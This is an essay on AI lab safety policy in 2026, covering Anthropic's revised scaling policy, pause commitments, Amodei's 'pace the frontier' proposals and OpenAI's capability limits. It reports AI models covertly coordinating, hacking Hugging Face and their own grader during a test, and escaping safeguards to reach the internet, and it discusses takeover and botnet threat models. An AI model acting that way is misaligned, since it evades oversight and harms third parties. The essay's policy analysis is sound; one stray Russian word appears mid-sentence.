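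Mowshowitz replies that everyone who does not want to be bound by a rule says they lack the information to choose the right one. Karnofsky argues that governments find it easier to require precautions that companies already take, and Mowshowitz considers this a reason for companies to commit to more. Karnofsky also finds public anger over broken commitments unhelpful, but Mowshowitz thinks this anger was the only thing that enforced the commitments.

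Karnofsky's best point is about distorted assessments, but it supports letting an outsider decide when a threshold has been crossed equally well. Version 3 requires an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and omits significant information. Some useful promises also need very little foresight. Williams and Freund suggest minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals, or requiring board approval for any model above a certain capability level.

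Thomas argues more narrowly that it was extremely hard to specify sensible thresholds years in advance, and that companies try out such rules voluntarily so that they can discover this before a government writes bad ones into law. He still feels something like grief for the spirit of the first version. His argument explains why Anthropic gave up on exact thresholds for distant capabilities, but not why it gave up the promise to pause, which could have applied whenever Anthropic itself judged the risk unacceptable. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also worries about losing the thresholds. He told TIME that without a fixed point that sets off an alarm, danger could build up gradually and nobody would react.

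Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended dropping the pause. He told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" while competitors were moving ahead quickly. If it stopped, Anthropic would probably lose its relevance and its understanding of the most advanced systems, even though it was not adding any risk in the scenario he described. The invented lab leader who expects careless rivals to take over reasons the same way.

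Kaplan's argument depends heavily on the assumption that Anthropic adds no risk. Anthropic's first Risk Report, which Mowshowitz discusses in his sequel, lists three ways the company may speed up its rivals: they can train on its models' answers, pick up its ideas, and see from its sales that there is money to be made. The report says it is not obvious whether faster AI development raises or lowers the overall risk. Mowshowitz thinks it obviously raises the risk, or at least that this should be the strong default. Kaplan's argument works better for a lab in the middle of the field than for one that may be in front, as Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was by then.

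### What counts as a commitment

Kaplan also said that if all its competitors were transparently doing the right thing, Anthropic was "committed to doing as well or better". Mowshowitz told him to stop using the word "committed". Thomas proposed "committed to under this policy", but Mowshowitz preferred Habryka's suggestion, "intending". In the sequel, Mowshowitz calls version 3 "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He most regrets that nothing in it has to happen before a model's release, and that Anthropic no longer has to keep itself physically able to pause. Several of the recommendations ask developers for a "strong argument" that their models are safe, and Anthropic would presumably judge its own argument. Mowshowitz accepts Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 is unlikely to sabotage anything, mainly because the model is not yet capable enough, but he expects Anthropic to keep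 finding such arguments strong after he no longer does.

We can tell whether a company's policy is a commitment or only an intention when the company would rather not follow it. So far, Anthropic's new policy has had fairly easy tests. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters, almost three months early. However, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the company probably missed a deadline for publishing its analysis of a new model, Claude Mythos, though it attributes the lapse mostly to poor organisation. Neither case required a sacrifice as large as a pause.

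On 2 April, the day after the first of Mowshowitz's posts, Anthropic revised the wording to clarify that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. By July, Anthropic had written in the policy that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in situations the appendix did not cover. Outsiders could not tell from this wording when Anthropic would pause, or whether it had failed to pause when the policy called for it.

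Karnofsky may already have written something more informative, a private document setting out when he would favour a unilateral pause. Mowshowitz mentions the document, and Karnofsky confirms that it exists and says he may turn it into a public piece. Karnofsky also says that a pause by Anthropic alone could be right in some plausible future circumstances. He does not want to commit the company to one because whether to pause depends on the political environment and on who would find the evidence convincing, and he has very little confidence that anyone can turn these considerations into a robust rule.

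That is a good reason not to make the document binding, but a weak reason to keep it private. Publishing it would show what would change the mind of Karnofsky, who led the writing of the policy. If those things later happened, Anthropic's staff and the public could ask why the company was not pausing, and Karnofsky could explain what he had got wrong. He has some reason to hesitate, since readers took the first RSP for a firmer promise than he thought it was and might do so again. The document also gives only his own views, which Anthropic's chief executive and board might not share. Even so, publishing it would meet Mowshowitz's demand better than any p(doom) would, without the rigid rule that Karnofsky objects to.

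### A promise from Mowshowitz

In the April post, Mowshowitz expected Anthropic to use its competitors as an excuse to go ahead despite almost any risk if stopping would be expensive. He committed to saying publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period in a way that was "importantly costly", and he asked readers to remind him if he forgot.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It is too early to call this pause extended, and its cost is unclear because the company's shares jumped on the news (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The 2023 policy provided for both delaying releases and pausing scaling, and delaying releases is the milder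 measure. Mowshowitz did not say how many months or how much lost revenue would be enough, so, like Anthropic, he will have to judge for himself whether his condition has been met.

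## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier development

In September 2026, warnings from inside Anthropic reached a mass audience. Jacob Coxon resigned from the company on 8 September. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and said there was no plan yet for superintelligence. His estimate was more specific than Amodei's 25% because it covered a single outcome over a set period. But "over 10%" gives only a lower bound, so his private estimate could be 12% or 60%.

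Some critics dismissed the number as marketing, and others took it as evidence of recklessness. The two charges are hard to reconcile, since the first assumes people at Anthropic don't believe what they say and the second assumes they do. Four days after Coxon left, Amodei acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that warning the public gets Anthropic accused of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture.

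Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, was suspicious for a different reason. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but pointed out that Amodei's own company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. In a companion piece, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he added that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay the share offering. The offering went ahead on 19 November, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Delaying it would have been a costly sign of sincerity, but would not have directly slowed the training of any model, so the decision to go ahead is weak evidence about what Amodei believes.

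### The employees' letter

Lab staff had already asked for something close to Mowshowitz's pause button. In July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other labs signed an open letter, which had 1,134 signatures according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. In the passage quoted by Reece (2026), they wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight. They were asking for the ability to slow down, without asking anyone to use it. Someone who puts the risk at 2% could sign that as comfortably as someone who puts it at 60%, which may help explain why so many did.

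Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* follows the debate that came next over when slowing down would be prudent and whether preparing to do so made sense. An incident at OpenAI changed that debate. OpenAI had spent months training models that shared what amounted to a message board, and it discovered this only after its models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity test.

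Mowshowitz thought the people who became far more alarmed were right to, given what they had previously believed about how hard alignment is, what current models can do and how well the labs supervised them. As should happen with a crux, people who had been relying on the labs to watch their models closely lost a reason for optimism, while those who already expected poor supervision had less to revise.

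### Amodei's first essay

Amodei wrote that two things had convinced him to call for slower development. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, which he thought might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Neither of his two reasons was a probability of catastrophe.

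He named the period from March to September 2027, so people can check his worry against events much sooner than they could a p(doom). But he wrote "could", as in his earlier essay, so a year without a botnet would not prove him wrong.

Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Researchers can learn much more from current models. He believes that even an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

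His plan had three steps, with different conditions attached:

- Each lab gives outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its rivals did.
- Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. This requires the whole industry, and some of it requires government support.
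- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, which depends on being able to verify that everyone complies.

Only the first step was a commitment, and it does not slow development by itself. Amodei considers it essential to the other steps because rivals will not trust a promise to go slower that nobody can check. He also said that pacing does not mean halting training. Two months later, Leicht (2026) wrote in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that still no one knew what pacing meant or how to carry it out, and warned that policymakers would adopt a flawed version if nobody prepared a better one.

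### Who agreed, and to what

Altman agreed the same day that the industry needed to pace the frontier, and said OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Karpf reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, responded favourably too. Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also agreed within hours, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dissented (Parekh, 2026, *AI*).

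Outsiders can check whether OpenAI admits evaluators, as Altman promised. It is much harder to hold him, Hassabis or Musk to their agreement to pace the frontier. Still, the exchange provides a little evidence about how likely other labs are to copy a cautious step, the question that mattered most to the hypothetical lab leader who feared careless rivals. Within a day, Anthropic's main competitor promised to copy this one. But the step required little sacrifice, and a lab that admits evaluators might still refuse to stop training.

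### Cosmic dice

Amodei (2026) dislikes thinking about the danger of AI as a single probability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the risk depends on what developers and governments do, and that the right choices can make it very small.

This is a reasonable objection to quoting 25% with no explanation, but he should still give a separate estimate for each choice. "Very small" is a rough estimate for the case in which everyone chooses well. If he also gave one for the current race, readers could see how much he thinks a slowdown would reduce the risk.

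Mowshowitz calls Amodei's view the "operational excellence theory" of alignment, and says Amodei asserts it more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz accepts that careless developers can make the risks much worse, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he thinks Amodei has to believe that competence and moderate caution are enough, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy.

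Amodei calls this strategy a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic shows that responsible practices are possible and puts pressure on other companies to adopt them. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this but says candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may mention a practice because they think they should, which would give rivals a false impression of what matters to recruits.

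Mowshowitz's more basic objection is that Anthropic, by racing towards superintelligence in order to lead on safety, encourages its competitors both to race and to work on safety. He thinks the added safety doesn't justify the added racing, because he considers even Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate". Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. His case therefore depends on how much influence Anthropic would lose by falling to second place, and he says only that it would be less powerful there.

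Lifland, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, thinks the главное disagreement with Amodei is over how many more years alignment needs. He and his colleagues do not think anyone is a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. They think many years of slowdown are needed, far longer than the US lead over China, so they would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try hard to negotiate an international deal. If China seemed determined to race regardless, they would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Their plan therefore includes a condition for restarting, though someone would still have to judge China's intentions.

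### Five principles for a law

In his second essay, Amodei asks Congress to regulate the companies at or near the frontier. Each of his five principles can be broken down into a triggering event, a required action and a way to check that the action was taken.

| Principle | Trigger | Required action | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | A company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally | Assess alignment, monitoring and security risks; disclose serious incidents | Mostly the company's own work, unless combined with the next two |
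| Testing and auditing | A frontier model | Submit to mandatory tests; the government may block a model that poses an unacceptable risk | Government agencies or testers they license |
| Embedded evaluators | None, since access is continuous | Give outsiders roughly the access of an employee | The evaluators themselves |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | A model has significantly greater capabilities | Wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models | Evaluators could confirm it; an agency could lengthen the wait |
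| Pacing | A model reaches a capability threshold | Block training or deployment unless safety and security have kept up | Depends on outside testing |

The first principle would apply from the start of training, which is unusually early. By contrast, version 3 of Anthropic's scaling policy required nothing before a model's release, which was what Mowshowitz most regretted about it. However, a company could satisfy the principle by writing down that the risk was high and carrying on.

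The power to block models is meant to prevent that, but "unacceptable risk" is as vague as it was when Altman called a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. Amodei wants a well-defined process that avoids arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports the power to block but doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so poor. He would still rather the government made those calls than the companies. A law would need the kind of number that Amodei prefers not to give, because officials would have to decide how much risk is too much.

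Amodei compares the embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In September, Karpf objected that bank supervision works only because the government can impose serious penalties. That was a strong objection to evaluators whom a company had invited in and could ask to leave. It is weaker against the November proposal, which would let an agency stop a model based on what the evaluators found.

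The speed limit is the most precise of the five. AI companies have for years used AI for tasks such as writing code that filters data, and Lifland quotes Amodei's view that recursive self-improvement is a spectrum from such tasks to models that build their successors with no human involvement. A waiting period sets a limit without anyone having to decide where a given task falls on this spectrum. But companies could still use the new model for safety research during the wait, and as Mowshowitz has noted, making models safer also tends to make them more useful, so evaluators would have to work out whether the research was really for safety.

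Lifland and his colleagues used a model of AI progress to estimate the effect of the 60 to 90 day wait if it began in January 2027. They assumed that it would cover every small improvement, which they call generous. Under that assumption, the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians from very wide ranges.

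The last principle resembles Anthropic's original scaling policy, since it ties each step up in capability to a matching improvement in safeguards. Anthropic said it dropped its own promise to pause because its rivals would carry on, and a law binding every American frontier lab would partly address that concern. Somebody would still have to judge whether the safeguards were good enough. The AI Futures Project would rather cap the computing power that companies use for research to make AI more capable.

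Larsen and Dean's version, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), would require companies to report how they use their computing power and an independent auditor to check the figures. In one example, the share going to capabilities research falls from 64% to 19%, and most of the freed computing power goes to serving customers. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", their name for runaway self-improvement, by a year. They think a year is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up something more durable. Their proposal is easier to enforce than Amodei's fifth principle because an auditor can count computing power without deciding whether a model is safe, but companies would have an incentive to label capabilities research as something else.

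Mowshowitz strongly agrees with two of Amodei's conditions for any federal law, that states should remain free to pass stricter rules and that companies should stay liable for harm caused by their carelessness. He would let Congress override state laws on matters such as deepfakes and content labels, but on frontier safety only within the narrowest limits. He considers liability vital but insufficient, because the companies' incentives differ from the public's. He also agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions.

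Mowshowitz is less hopeful that anyone can set the speed. In his post on handoverism, the idea of letting AIs take charge, he discusses computer scientist Boaz Barak's proposal to keep humans in control by using well-aligned AIs to monitor the others. He called it excellent for its type. But even this would need a cap on the rate of progress, and Mowshowitz responded "Yikes" to the fact that Barak did not know a good way to set or implement one.

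### What Anthropic did alone

Amodei also announced several steps Anthropic was taking without waiting for Congress. It postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to at least January, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on security and alignment. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, after dozens had already moved. Anthropic also announced a pause in releasing new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse.

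The delay and the release pause both have conditions for ending, but Anthropic decides when it has met them. Its 14-day waiting period is closer to what Mowshowitz asks for. Whenever Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait two weeks before using that model to make its successors more capable. Anthropic states the trigger, the action and the length, and the evaluators now working inside the company could verify that it complies. The main weaknesses are that Anthropic calls the waiting period an experiment and that it is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for everyone.

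Olle Häggström, a longtime critic of the race to superintelligence, had compared Amodei's first essay to a driver lost in fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes to slow from 90 km/h to 50. After Amodei's second essay, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that 85 would have been more accurate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that the dangerous period lasts six more generations of Claude. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks.

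Even that overstates the likely delay, because Anthropic's researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait. Lifland and his colleagues estimate that a 14-day wait maintained throughout the takeoff would postpone fully automated AI research by about two weeks and the automation of white-collar work by about four. They call this "non-negligible" and see some value in practising. They expect much less from the six-week training delay. In their model it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which they think is a slight underestimate. Research continues during the delay, so the model that starts training in January should be better than the one Anthropic would have started in November.

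Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland are measuring different things: if Anthropic were three months ahead, six weeks would use up nearly half of its lead, even if the world gained only a few days. The delay is therefore better evidence that Anthropic is willing to give up some of its lead for caution than that it can reduce the danger alone. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that it sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't.

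### OpenAI's limits

On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Labs would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make this commitment.

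The proposal has the form of a conditional commitment, but as Constantin points out, it does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it or what would happen to a lab that didn't. It does suggest measuring perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, and a better model that always gives it a one-in-two chance has a perplexity of 2. Outsiders could test every lab's models on the same text and compare the results, which is an advantage over "unacceptable risk". But better tools or later training can make a model more dangerous without lowering its perplexity.

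Altman and Brockman also want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This is closer to what matters for safety than a measure such as perplexity, but it is harder to measure. They would need to connect the two, for instance by setting a perplexity score that no lab may go beyond until it has passed a particular test of monitoring.

OpenAI's recent conduct is more informative than its proposal. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September because one of them had got round its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI acted on its own, and says the delay came "at a real competitive cost". If it announced that it would do the same whenever a model escaped in this way, that would be a clearer condition than any in the essay.

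### Whether rivals may lawfully agree

These proposals depend largely on competitors slowing down together, which may be illegal. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argued that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter labs from testing models together or sharing safety information, even when this is clearly beneficial. When Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated and verified pause the following year, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned that antitrust law might prevent it. Amodei wrote in his first essay that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and asked the US government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks. Altman said safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

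A lab that publishes a condition on its own has made no agreement with anyone, so Felstead's objection should apply to it less, though how much less probably depends on the condition. A promise to stop training if one of the lab's own models escapes does not involve competitors, and neither does Anthropic's 14-day wait. A promise to pause if named rivals pause is more open to the objection, because it invites them to do the same. If a court treated such an invitation as part of an agreement, the promises most useful for ending a race would carry the most legal risk.

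Congress could avoid this legal problem by imposing the same limits on every company, since the companies would not need to reach an agreement with each other. Until it does, executives have a legal reason to be vague about how they would respond to a rival's pause. That reason doesn't excuse them from saying how likely they think a catastrophe is, or which events in their own labs would make them stop.
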